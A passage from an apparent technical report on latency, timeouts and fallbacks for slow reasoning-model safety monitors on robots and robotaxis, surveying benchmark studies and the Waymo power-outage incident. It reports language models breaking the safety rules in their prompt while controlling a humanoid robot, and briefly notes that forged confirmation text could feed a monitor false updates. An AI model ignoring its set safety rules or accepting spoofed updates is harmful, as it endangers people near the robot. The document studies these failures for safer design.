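*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) varied how much language models reasoned during tasks on a simulated phone whose clock keeps running while the model thinks. Some tasks are time-sensitive, such as messaging colleagues and ordering a taxi if nobody replies within three minutes. Others require a long series of changes in the right order, such as updating many contacts. The table shows the success rates of OpenAI's GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning.

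| Reasoning level | Long series of changes | Time-sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High | 69.2% | 0.0% |

When the researchers stopped the clock during thinking, success on the time-sensitive tasks at the high level rose from 0% to 34.4%. The model could therefore solve about a third of them but always finished too late. More reasoning did not hurt Claude 4 Sonnet, however, which scored 8.1% on these tasks without extended thinking and 8.5% with it. Newer models are faster and more capable, so these scores are weak evidence of how well current systems would do.

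### Giving the monitor new facts while it thinks

If the delivery robot's camera detects a bed entering the corridor while the monitor is still reasoning, the robot could restart the monitor with a new snapshot. But if the scene changed at random times, once every 20 seconds on average, a monitor that needs 20 seconds to answer would finish only 37% of its attempts. The robot could instead add the new observation to the reasoning already under way.

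Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested this on mathematics and programming problems. They gave the model an altered version of each problem, let it start reasoning, and then inserted a correction that it needed to reach the right answer. For example, a programming problem might at first allow scores from 0 upwards, and the correction would change the minimum to 1. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late in the reasoning.

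The main cause was what the researchers call *self-doubt*. The model questions whether the correction is genuine, compares it with the original problem, and often continues with the old version. Self-doubt accounted for roughly 80% of the errors after corrections that came 30% of the way through the reasoning. The models did this even though they had been instructed to expect updates.

The researchers then added a short passage after each correction, written as if it were the model's own thought, confirming that the user had provided the update. This removed the loss on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on the harder ones, but some models still performed poorly when programming problems changed. Continuing from the correction usually took fewer tokens than starting again. In a robot, trusted sensor software would have to add the confirmation, because otherwise anyone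 who could imitate the confirmation could give the monitor false updates.

Wu and colleagues also tested what happens when a model has to finish early. Models generally gave better answers when stopped later, as the thinking-time formula assumes. But some continued to reason inside the answer, which the researchers call *reasoning leakage*. This could make their answers up to ten times as long as usual, so stopping the thinking did not produce a quick reply. When the researchers only asked for a faster answer, some models *panicked*, ending their reasoning almost at once and often answering wrongly. Accuracy on hard problems fell by up to 30%. A designer who wants an answer in 8 seconds therefore can't assume that a model that normally takes 20 will give a good one on request.

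The study mostly used open models and gave each only one correction. Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters handled corrections reasonably well, but one with 1.7 billion had trouble even on easy problems. That is a concern for robots that can run only a small model on board.

Training can teach even a fairly small model to use new facts. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on versions of Snake and Frogger, a game about crossing traffic. The game continued while the model reasoned, and each new state appeared in the middle of that reasoning. The researchers started with 1,600 tokens per game step and gradually lowered the number until the game ran at the target speed.

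The researchers compared this model with one trained in games that paused while it reasoned, and another that had to choose a move before each game step, which cut off any longer reasoning. The table gives results for a Frogger task that none of the models had practised. "Too late" means that a car hit the player while the model was still reasoning, and "wrong move" means that the model's move caused the collision.

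| Training | Won, 400 tokens per step | Won, 50 tokens per step | Too late, 50 tokens | Wrong move, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits | 49% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Reasoning cut off at each step | 97% | 24% | 0% | 76% |
| New states during reasoning | 95% | 69% | 19% | 12% |

The two kinds of failure correspond roughly to the two terms of the thinking-time formula. Unlimited thinking removed the wrong moves but left the player in the road, while a strict limit got the player out of the road but left wrong moves in. The model that received new states had learned to adjust its thinking to the situation. But with 400 tokens per step, the strict limit worked just as well, so the more complex training is worthwhile only when time is short.

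Showing the model new states helped most when it also had more tokens to reason about them. In Snake, on tasks like those in training, showing new states raised the average reward from 0.56 to 0.94 with 200 tokens per step, but only from 0.55 to 0.60 with 50. Starting with slow games and speeding them up further raised the 50-token reward to 0.85.

In this study, AgileThinker earned only 18% of the available reward on average in unfamiliar tasks. But Schneider and colleagues used a much smaller model than the original study did, and gave AgileThinker at most 400 tokens per step, a tenth of what it had in the original study's fastest games. AgileThinker may need enough time in each step for the second model to read the planner's reasoning. All of these results come from simple two-dimensional games with a single small model.

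### Learning when to think

A system can also save time by skipping the slow model in simple situations. In *When Should a Robot Think?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy to make this choice for a simulated household robot. At each step, the policy uses the current task, recent successes and failures, and the remaining computing budget to choose between acting directly, getting a plan from a language model, and getting a plan followed by a check. Training rewarded the policy for finishing the task and penalized it for each second it took.

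On navigation tasks, a robot that reasoned at every step succeeded 84.0% of the time and took 42.3 seconds. When a learned policy decided when to reason, the robot succeeded 82.7% of the time and took 25.1 seconds. With a hand-written rule that called for reasoning when the robot seemed uncertain, it succeeded 72.4% of the time and took 27.6 seconds. In a separate test on abstract tasks, the researchers suddenly reduced the computing budget partway through. The learned policy cut its calls to the language model from 11.3 to 7.6 per task, while the hand-written rule made slightly more calls than before.

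The simulated home does not change while the robot thinks, so the study measures how much time a robot can save, not how many outdated decisions it can avoid. The policy also estimates difficulty mainly from its own recent failures, which are a weak signal for a safety monitor because a robot may get no warning before its first serious mistake. AESOP's fast detector, which looks for unfamiliar scenes, would be a better trigger for the slow model.

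### How much of this applies to monitors?

Most of these experiments measure agents that choose actions, whereas a slow monitor limits what another component may do. In Frogger, a player that is still waiting for an answer stands in the road. A delivery robot still has a fast policy and an enforcer that respond to obstacles, and designs such as AESOP and Iqbal's deadlines keep a fallback available while the monitor reasons. If these work, a slow answer lengthens the trip instead of causing a collision. The steep falls in the game scores therefore probably overstate the danger for a robot with a good fallback.

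The thinking-time formula can include the harm done by waiting. If a wrong constraint does as much harm as a 10-minute delay, each second the robot waits does 1/600 as much harm as a wrong constraint. This adds 0.0017 to $\lambda$, which shortens the best thinking time from 20 seconds to 15 in the corridor that changes every 17 minutes. The monitor should answer sooner when the robot's delivery is harder to postpone.

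However, neither a fallback nor running the monitor in parallel with the robot's actions corrects an outdated answer. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) describes a robot monitor that needs about 27 milliseconds of computation but makes the controller wait only 0.008 milliseconds, because it runs while the robot moves. Its result is still based on an observation at least 27 milliseconds old. A delay that short is harmless, but a reasoning model's 20-second delay is not.

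Monitors have an advantage over agents that plan every move because they can set rules, which go out of date more slowly than snapshots. Long reasoning is therefore safest when a monitor is choosing rules and riskiest when it is judging snapshots of a busy scene.

False alarms also matter more for monitors than for game players, and reasoning can make this problem worse even when nothing changes. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as classifiers to detect unsafe text or answers unsupported by a source. Reasoning first usually improved overall accuracy. But a model that the researchers had trained for safety checks caught 77% of the unsafe texts while flagging 15% of the safe ones. If a robot's monitor had that false alarm rate and checked every 2 seconds, the robot would stop without cause about every 13 seconds.

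The researchers then raised the alarm threshold until no more than 1% of safe texts caused an alarm. At that threshold, the model caught 40.0% of unsafe texts when it answered directly, but only 13.8% when it reasoned first, because its confidence tended to grow as it reasoned, whether it was right or wrong. In one case, another model's estimate of the chance that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. When a model is nearly certain about many of its false alarms, a threshold high enough to exclude them also excludes most of the correct alarms.

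Reasoning did not have this effect on every dataset. On questions about Covid-19 research, the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers at the 1% limit when it reasoned, and 26.6% when it did not. Averaging its scores from the two methods raised this to 79.2%, and across the datasets for this task the average generally matched or beat the better method. A monitor could use the score without reasoning immediately and switch to the average when the reasoning finishes, although Chegini and colleagues did not test this. They also used fixed texts as inputs, so any harm from outdated observations would add to the losses they measured.

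A reasoning monitor given too little time may return no answer. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro as safety judges on 100 prompts. With a limit of 500 tokens, all three were almost always right. With a limit of 16, they used every token on reasoning and returned empty answers, which the surrounding software then had to treat as either safe or unsafe. The smooth curve in the thinking-time formula therefore applies only above some minimum time, which a designer has to find by testing.

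Tests of monitors should also measure when the answer comes. For robot failure monitors, *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) defines the detection time as the first moment when the monitor's risk score passes the alarm threshold. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, use a score that gives less credit for a detected failure the later the alarm comes:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{detected}}\left(1 - \frac{t_i}{T_i}\right) + \frac{N_{\text{quiet}}}{N_{\text{succ}}}\right],$$

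where $t_i$ is the time of the first alarm in failed run $i$, $T_i$ is the length of that run, and $N_{\text{fail}}$ and $N_{\text{succ}}$ are the numbers of failed and successful runs. $N_{\text{quiet}}$ is the number of successful runs without a false alarm. An alarm at the start of a failed run earns full credit, and one at the very end earns none.

The time-weighted score changed which monitor ranked higher. In simulated tasks with the robot policy OpenVLA, an existing monitor called FIPER had an ordinary accuracy of 0.808, averaged over failed and successful runs, and the researchers' own monitor, ReAP, had 0.770. With the time-weighted score, FIPER fell to 0.559 and ReAP to 0.701. On average, FIPER's first alarm came 81% of the way through a failed run and ReAP's came 33% through, counting a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run.

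The delay here depends on how soon each monitor's risk score rises, not on how long a model reasons. The same test would work for a reasoning monitor if $t_i$ were the moment its answer takes effect, so that the delay included thinking time. A fairer version would also compare $t_i$ with the last moment when the robot could still avoid the failure. An alarm halfway through a run may leave enough time to rescue a slow task, but it is too late if the robot has already dropped the glass.

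## What happens when the monitor is late, overloaded or silent?

In the examples so far, the delivery robot's monitor has usually taken 2 seconds to answer. A real monitor might take 2 seconds for most requests and 20 for a few, and occasionally return nothing. The robot needs its fallback in those rare cases, so its designers have to know how slow the slowest answers are and what the enforcer should do when no answer arrives.

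### Why average latency misleads

A model's reasoning can vary in length even when the question stays the same. *Beyond Prediction* (2026), a paper on scheduling requests to language models, reports that output length varies widely for the same prompt and settings, partly because models choose words at random. Network delays also vary. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven self-driving companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives May Mobility's usual one-way delay between a car and its remote staff as 100 to 140 milliseconds, and its worst case as 500. Server delays can vary even more. In one set-up measured in *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026), the median wait for the start of an answer was 0.52 seconds, but one request in 20 waited more than 12.5 seconds.

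Harder questions often take longer to answer. In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) put a faster model in front of a reasoning model and passed on only the questions the faster model was unsure about. When half of the questions went to the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, the two models' average times suggested that latency would fall by about 36%. It fell by only 26%, because R1 took longer than its average on the harder questions. They call this *latency drag*. It probably also affects designs like AESOP, which call the slow model only for unusual scenes, so designers should measure latency on those scenes.

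A deadline can remove the most useful answers. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 accept or reject samples in a simulated laboratory, where the system fell back on rejecting a sample if the answer was late. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point, and accepting a bad one lost 1. With a 2.1-second deadline, the on-time answers from the model's thinking mode beat rejecting by about 0.05 points, and the late ones would have beaten it by about 0.25. An answer that agrees with the fallback adds nothing, and the model tended to think longer when its answer made a difference.

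Multiplying the share of answers that arrive on time by the average value of all answers therefore overestimates what the system gains. If every answer is valid, the overestimate is

$$t\,(1-t)\,(v_{\text{late}} - v_{\text{on}}),$$

where $t$ is the share on time, and $v_{\text{late}}$ and $v_{\text{on}}$ are the average values of late and on-time answers. Suppose half the answers are on time, with values of 0.35 for late answers and 0.05 for the others. The simple estimate is $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, but the system gains only 0.025. The size of this effect depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 already made good decisions without thinking, and the researchers detected neither a benefit from thinking nor an effect of the deadline.

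### Many robots, one reviewer

Requests also have to wait for each other. Suppose one person reviews requests from a fleet of delivery robots and clears 6 a minute on average. If requests arrive at random, and most reviews are short but a few are long (an exponential distribution), the mean time from request to answer is

$$W = \frac{1}{c - a},$$

where $c$ is the 6 requests a minute that the reviewer can clear and $a$ is the number that arrive per minute.

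| Requests per minute | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time to an answer | One request in 20 takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 s | 1 min |
| 4.5 | 75% | 40 s | 2 min |
| 5.4 | 90% | 100 s | 5 min |
| 5.9 | 98% | 10 min | 30 min |

If each robot sends one request every 10 minutes, 30 robots send 3 requests a minute and 54 send 5.4. That 80% increase in robots makes the wait five times as long. At 6 requests a minute or more, the queue grows without limit for as long as the requests keep coming. Robots that stop and wait send no new requests, which limits the queue but leaves them idle. With 90 robots that each drive for 10 minutes between requests, about 30 would be waiting at any moment.

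A short surge can cause delays long after it ends. If 9 requests a minute arrive for 10 minutes, about 30 build up, and a new one waits 5 minutes. If the rate then falls to 5.4, the backlog shrinks by only 0.6 requests a minute and takes another 50 minutes to clear. The formula also assumes that robots ask independently of each other. If the lifts fail and 30 robots ask at once, the last one waits 5 minutes for an answer, however quiet the rest of the day is.

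If the reviewer relies on the picture sent with the request, that picture is as old as the robot's whole wait by the time the answer arrives. The software can load a new picture when the reviewer opens the request, so that the picture is only as old as the review, but the robot still waits just as long.

The example fits people better than modern model servers, which work on many requests at once. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which 8 long requests shared a server with 40 short ones and increased the short ones' median time by only 2 to 7%. But the requests still share the server's capacity, and a rise in total output can hide late answers. When Barazandeh and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests to one graphics card from 8 to 56, its total output tripled, but it produced each answer at about half the speed and often started later. The share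 of thinking answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%.

### A humanoid robot with a language model in charge

In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026), language models turned an operator's commands into actions for a humanoid robot. The prompt contained five safety rules, such as moving at no more than 30% of full speed when a person is within a metre, and stopping if the camera disconnects. Each session had 100 commands with simulated sensor readings. The table combines five sessions per model, and its violations include cases where the model only partly followed a rule.

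| Model | Median time per command | 95th percentile | Violations in 500 commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.4 s | 13.0 s | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.9 s | 9.9 s | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9 s | 8.5 s | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B, on a local computer | 1.26 s | 1.66 s | 156 |

GPT-4o-mini had the lowest median delay of the three cloud models but the highest 95th percentile, so a designer who compared only medians would have chosen the model that was slowest in the worst cases. The local model was much faster than the cloud models but broke far more rules.

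Latency can also grow during a session. The software sends the model the whole conversation with every command, and a cache normally keeps the model from having to process the old part again. In an earlier run of Claude without the cache, median latency rose from 17.6 seconds early in the session to 85.0 seconds late in the session, an increase that a test of ten commands would have missed.

The study found no fixed time after which a model forgot its safety rules, but some models gradually stopped checking the facts that the rules depend on. Once the battery was low, Claude went up to 15 commands without checking the camera and the distance to people, and Gemini went up to 12. This caused no violation, because they were right to refuse all movement at that point. GPT-4o-mini refused commands for up to 8 turns after the camera had reconnected, because it relied on an earlier message that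 the camera was off, so its stale constraint was stricter than necessary.

Giving the models only the latest 20 messages and a summary of the rest removed this problem, and Claude and Gemini had one violation each. But GPT-4o-mini's violations nearly doubled, to 36. The shortened history no longer contained the early turns in which GPT-4o-mini had started routinely checking all the sensors.

A model can also fail to finish its reply. In an early trial, Gemini called the stop command hundreds of times without finishing, which left the robot unresponsive. The researchers then limited each turn to 20 calls, but Gemini still reached that limit on 21 turns.

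Bajrami and colleagues conclude that deterministic monitors on the robot itself, which this report calls enforcers, should handle time-critical limits. The camera rule allowed half a second for a response, and the cloud models' median response times were 9 to 12 times that. The language model should handle only decisions that can wait for a turn of conversation, such as how to hand someone a tool. Newer models would probably break fewer of these rules, but all five are simple thresholds that ordinary code can check in milliseconds.

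### Waymo's cars in a power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California regulator that the cars wait until someone answers, which makes this a blocking check with a person as the slow monitor.

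The arrangement worked for about five hours. The first lights failed at noon. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual number and answers slowed, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more there. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Some reports count the stops as cars and describe over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

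The network was probably not the main problem. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds to staff abroad. It also reports about 70 remote staff on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That many staff can be enough when cars ask for help at different times, but the outage gave many cars the same reason to ask at once.

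Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment, but they became outdated as the fleet grew, and it was now changing them to suit the fleet's current size. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident was a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software.

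SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that the stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Waymo's hotline for emergency services was overloaded too. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

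Answering requests in order of arrival may not clear such a jam, because some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some cars may have to move before others can. He also warns that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and staff can now mark a whole region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told a city hearing that cars at dark lights in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*), so one staff decision replaces many separate requests. Waymo also added a system for prioritising problems and gave hotline staff more training.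 KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company could not tell the hearing how many extra staff it had hired for surges. A state law gave operators until July 2026 to ensure that emergency services could reach a person within 30 seconds.

The change for dark signals does not cover other emergencies. Waymo paused its service again on 18 November 2026 after cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). This time the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

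### Limits on reasoning and waiting

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes inputs that can make a model reason much longer without improving its answer. One defence is a fixed budget of thinking tokens. Another is to stop the reasoning early, and *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) lists methods that do this using signals such as the model's confidence. The detector in *ROM* (2026) reads the model's internal states during reasoning and intervenes when further reasoning appears redundant. This reduced the total response time by 20 to 70% on two models. The detector has to distinguish repetition from useful self-correction, or it may stop the model just before the model corrects a mistake.

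These methods shorten many answers but can't guarantee that one will arrive, so the system needs a *timeout*, a limit on how long it waits before it uses something else. The timer has to run outside the model, since a model stuck in a loop can't be relied on to stop itself. For a moving robot, the braking deadline can serve as the timeout. A designer who sets the limit at the 95th percentile of test latencies should expect one request in 20 to time out in normal operation. The robot should cancel each request that times out, because otherwise repeated requests fill the queue with requests that no longer matter.

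A written rule or a quick model with a known maximum response time can replace the monitor. In the laboratory test with the 2.1-second deadline, Haiku's quick mode delivered more than twice the value of its thinking mode, but the quick mode did no better in a smaller repeat. A system could get the quick answer first and replace it if the more considered one arrives in time.

### Heartbeats and permissions that expire

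If a monitor sends a message only to change a constraint, silence may mean that nothing has changed or that the monitor has crashed. A *heartbeat* is a short message that the monitor sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. Suppose the delivery robot's monitor sends one every half-second, and the enforcer starts the fallback if none arrives for 1.5 seconds. At full speed, the robot can travel 2.25 metres before the enforcer reacts to a monitor crash. A shorter limit would reduce that distance but cause more needless stops when the network stalls.

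A heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is running. If that program is separate from the model, it can keep sending heartbeats while the model is stuck in a loop. A safer heartbeat includes the time of the latest observation the monitor has finished judging, so the enforcer can detect when the judgements stop.

A permission that expires unless the monitor renews it protects the robot if the monitor crashes or gets stuck in a loop. If "you may use this corridor" expires 10 seconds after the camera image behind it, the enforcer never acts on a permission based on an older image, whatever happens to the monitor. A permission that waited 8 seconds in a queue has only 2 seconds left. In normal operation the monitor takes a new image every 2 seconds, so the answer for the next image can take up to 8 seconds before the robot has to stop.

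A shorter expiry time gives more protection but makes more work. If a person has to renew each robot's permission every 10 minutes, 30 robots make 3 requests a minute. Cutting the period to about five and a half minutes raises this to 5.4 requests a minute. If the requests arrive at random, the mean wait then rises from 20 to 100 seconds, and more permissions expire while their renewals are still in the queue.

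A prohibition, by contrast, should stay in force until someone cancels it. If "keep out of this corridor" expired when the monitor crashed, the robot could enter a corridor that was still unsafe. The drawback is that some prohibitions will outlast their reasons, as GPT-4o-mini's refusals did after the camera reconnected.

### Fail-open or fail-closed

If no answer comes, a *fail-closed* system blocks the action and a *fail-open* system lets it proceed. Failing closed costs time, and it can also cause harm if the stopped machine is in the way. Failing open risks the harm that the check was there to prevent. If the action would be unsafe with probability $p$ and would then do harm $H$, and stopping costs $C$, it is better to fail closed when

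$$pH > C.$$

If entering an unsafe corridor does as much harm as a 10-minute delay, and stopping delays the robot by 1 minute, the robot should stop when the chance that the corridor is unsafe is above 10%.

The right value of $p$ depends on why the monitor is silent. When a model is slow because the question is hard, its request is riskier than average. Zellinger and Thomson found that passing the 7.5% of questions with the longest reasoning to a person, whom they assumed to be always right, reduced one Qwen3 model's errors from 3% to 1%. That implies the model got about a quarter of those questions wrong, though OpenAI's o3 did not show this pattern. Where the pattern holds, a system that failed open would let through many of the actions that most needed a check. When the monitor is slow because of a queue, the delay is weak evidence about the individual request, and a simple rule may be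 good enough, like the one Waymo's cars already had for dark traffic lights.

The cost $C$ also changes when many machines stop together. One robotaxi that waits for two minutes is a nuisance, but several at one junction can block an ambulance. Smith questions whether pausing in a live traffic lane should count as a safe state. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to pull over if they can't reach remote staff in time. Pulling over is a better way to fail closed, but it works only if the car can find a place to stop without help.

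The choice can therefore differ between actions. The delivery robot should fail closed at a patient's door, where waiting does little harm and entering could be unwelcome. If it is blocking a bed at a corridor junction, it should move slowly to the nearest side bay without waiting for the monitor, while the enforcer keeps it away from people.

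## What can go wrong when a new constraint takes effect?

A monitor can issue a correct constraint on time and still cause harm if the fast policy can no longer satisfy it. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when its monitor correctly detects oil on the next 10 metres of road and forbids that stretch. The car would need 25 metres to stop even on a dry road, braking at 8 metres per second squared. Every available action now breaks the new constraint, although the car was within all its limits a moment earlier. If the enforcer responds by braking fully, the car may skid on the oil, whereas rolling across at a steady speed would have taken half a second.

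This can also happen at low speed. Suppose the delivery robot is creeping towards a patient's bed 1.5 metres away when the hospital doubles the required distance from 1 metre to 2. The barrier filter in the earlier example limited the robot's speed to half its margin per second, which allowed up to 0.25 metres per second forwards under the old distance. The margin is now −0.5 metres, so the same condition makes the robot reverse at 0.25 metres per second or more, and somebody may be standing behind it. An enforcer that blocked all movement inside a forbidden region would be no better, because it would leave the robot too close to the bed. Designers have to decide in advance how a robot should leave a region that has just become forbidden.

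### Two conditions for a safe update

Safari and Hoagg (2023), in *Time-Varying Soft-Maximum Control Barrier Functions for Safety*, study a robot that has no map and builds its limits from what its sensors detect. At regular intervals, the robot computes a new barrier function $b_k$, which is non-negative on a permitted set $S_k$. If $S$ is the set of states that are truly safe, their guarantee requires two things of every update:

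$$S_k \subseteq S, \qquad\qquad x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; x \in S_k,$$

where $x$ is the robot's state at the moment of the update. The first condition means that the new set permits nothing unsafe. The judgement of "open" for a corridor with a bed in it breaks this condition. The second means that a robot that is safe now must also be inside the new set. In the oil example, the new limit is accurate, so it meets the first condition, but the car is already breaking it when it arrives.

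The proof puts no limit on how hard the robot can brake or turn. A real robot does have limits, so its permitted set has to leave room to stop, as the safe set of a Simplex switch does.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a dissertation, includes these physical limits. It points out that obeying the old constraint perfectly can't guarantee that the robot is inside the new set, so the enforcer has to check this at the update or keep an extra margin. For stationary obstacles that first come into view at the edge of the sensor's range, it gives a condition for the robot to have room to avoid each new one:

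$$\rho - v_{\max}\,\Delta t > \beta,$$

where $\rho$ is the sensor's range, $v_{\max}$ the robot's top speed, $\Delta t$ the time between updates and $\beta$ roughly the braking distance. The delivery robot needs 1.125 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second. With updates every 0.2 seconds, it must be able to detect obstacles more than 1.4 metres away.

The formula assumes that each observation takes effect immediately. The slow monitor's constraint can be 4 seconds old, and the robot travels 6 metres in that time, so the monitor would have to recognise a hazard more than 7.1 metres away. Even then, a robot with room to avoid each obstacle separately may not be able to avoid them all. One of the dissertation's test vehicles drives at a constant speed and can only turn, so the turn that avoids a new obstacle may lead it into an old one.

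### Blending one limit into the next

A barrier filter limits how fast the margin shrinks, but that doesn't help if an update makes the margin jump from 0.5 to −0.5 in a single step. Safari and Hoagg therefore blend successive updates so that the margin changes smoothly.

They combine the most recent barrier functions with a *soft maximum*, a smooth approximation of the largest of several numbers:

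$$\operatorname{softmax}_\kappa(z_1,\dots,z_N) = \frac{1}{\kappa}\log\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\kappa z_i}\right).$$

The result is never more than the true maximum and falls short of it by at most $(\log N)/\kappa$. Between update $k$ and the next, the filter uses the function

$$h(x,t) = \operatorname{softmax}_\kappa\big(b_{k-1},\,\dots,\,b_{k-N+1},\;\; \eta\, b_k + (1-\eta)\, b_{k-N}\big),$$

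where the weight $\eta$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 during the interval. The newest function $b_k$ gradually replaces the oldest, $b_{k-N}$, while the ones in between stay in force. If every function in the formula is negative at some point, then so is their blend. Any point where $h$ is non-negative must therefore lie in at least one of the recent permitted sets, and if those sets are all truly safe, the point is safe too. Keeping older sets also lets a robot with a narrow field of view use space that it has seen but is no longer facing.

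Safari and Hoagg tested this on a simulated wheeled robot with lidar, a laser distance sensor, that had a range of 5 metres and updated every 0.2 seconds. The robot reached three goals among stationary obstacles without a collision, both with an all-round view and with a 100-degree view. A later paper, *Time-Varying Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety in Unmapped and Dynamic Environments* (Safari and Hoagg, 2024), compared a version of the method with a filter that had a perfect map from the start. The robot without a map took 2 to 8% longer to settle at its goal.

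Moving obstacles make the first condition harder to meet, because the blend still uses old sets. In the 2024 version, each set has to remain safe for $N+1$ update intervals after the robot perceives it. If no obstacle moves faster than $\bar{v}$ and updates come every $T$ seconds, a margin of $(N+1)T\bar{v}$ is enough, which is the rate-times-age bound again. With updates every 0.2 seconds and obstacles that move at up to 0.5 metres per second, the margin is 20 centimetres for $N = 1$ and 50 centimetres for $N = 4$.

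In 1,000 random trials for each number of moving obstacles, the robot avoided collisions 98.2% of the time with 5 obstacles, 85.8% with 10 and 67.8% with 15. The researchers explain that crowding can leave no overlap between one permitted set and the next, so the robot has no permitted position while one replaces the other.

An obstacle that appears suddenly, such as a box that falls into the robot's path, breaks the first condition, because the sets that the robot perceived before the box fell still permit the place where it landed. If the box is too close for the robot to stop, the second condition fails as well. Blending makes things worse by delaying the correction. Suppose $N = 1$, and the old function gives that place a margin of 2 and the new one gives it a margin of −1. The blend is $2 - 3\eta$, which stays positive until the new function has two thirds of the weight. With the curve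 used in the 2023 tests, this takes 59% of the update interval, which is 0.12 seconds for the lidar but would be 1.2 seconds for a monitor that updates every 2 seconds. Blending therefore suits a robot that is gradually exploring a building, but the constraint for a newly detected danger should take full effect at once.

### Will there still be a safe action at the next step?

The problem also arises for planners that use *model predictive control*. Such a planner computes actions for several steps ahead, carries out the first one, and then plans again. It needs *recursive feasibility*, which *Minimization of Constraint Violation Probability in Model Predictive Control* (2020) defines as the property that if the planning problem has a solution at one step, it also has one at the next. Without this property, the planner could take a safe action and then have no safe action available at the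 next step.

The usual proof, like AESOP's, reuses the old plan and adds one safe step at the end. This works only if the rest of the old plan still obeys the constraints.

Batkovic, Falcone and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Trajectory Tracking in Uncertain Environments*, extend the proof to constraints that the planner doesn't know in advance. They write a constraint as $g \leq 0$ and require that

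$$g_{n|k+1}(x,u) \leq g_{n|k}(x,u),$$

where $g_{n|k}$ is the constraint for a future time $n$ as predicted at time $k$. New information may loosen a predicted constraint but never tighten it. The planner must also be able to reach a known safe state, such as a parking space, by the end of every plan.

A planner can meet this requirement by predicting the worst case. Suppose a pedestrian can walk at up to 1.6 metres per second. For a moment 2 seconds ahead, the planner forbids everything within 3.2 metres of where they are now. If they walk 1 metre towards the robot's route in the first second, they can cover at most another 1.6 metres in the next. That puts them at most 2.6 metres closer to the route than where they started, which is inside the region the planner had already forbidden. The planner also has to allow for people it can't see, as in the earlier case of a nurse behind a door.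 *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) uses the same principle. Its permitted set for each future moment can only grow, so the first plan remains valid to the end.

Quan, Jeddi and colleagues (2025) write in *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems* that new information often tightens a constraint in practice. They divide constraints into hard ones, such as avoiding a collision, and adjustable ones, such as limits on how sharply a car brakes. When an update leaves no valid plan, the planner relaxes the adjustable constraints in a fixed order. In their simulation, a car was approaching a crossing when the measured position of a pedestrian jumped 1 metre closer. Relaxing the limit on sudden changes in acceleration was not enough, so the planner also relaxed the limit on braking. About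 a second later it could restore the braking limit, and the car stopped before reaching the pedestrian.

This was a single scenario, and the guarantee covers only jumps up to a certain size. After a larger jump, the algorithm reports failure and exits, so the car still needs a fallback. *Minimization of Constraint Violation Probability in Model Predictive Control* instead looks for the actions least likely to break the constraint. Its planning problem can still be solved when the bounds on the uncertainty change, but even the best available action may be dangerous.

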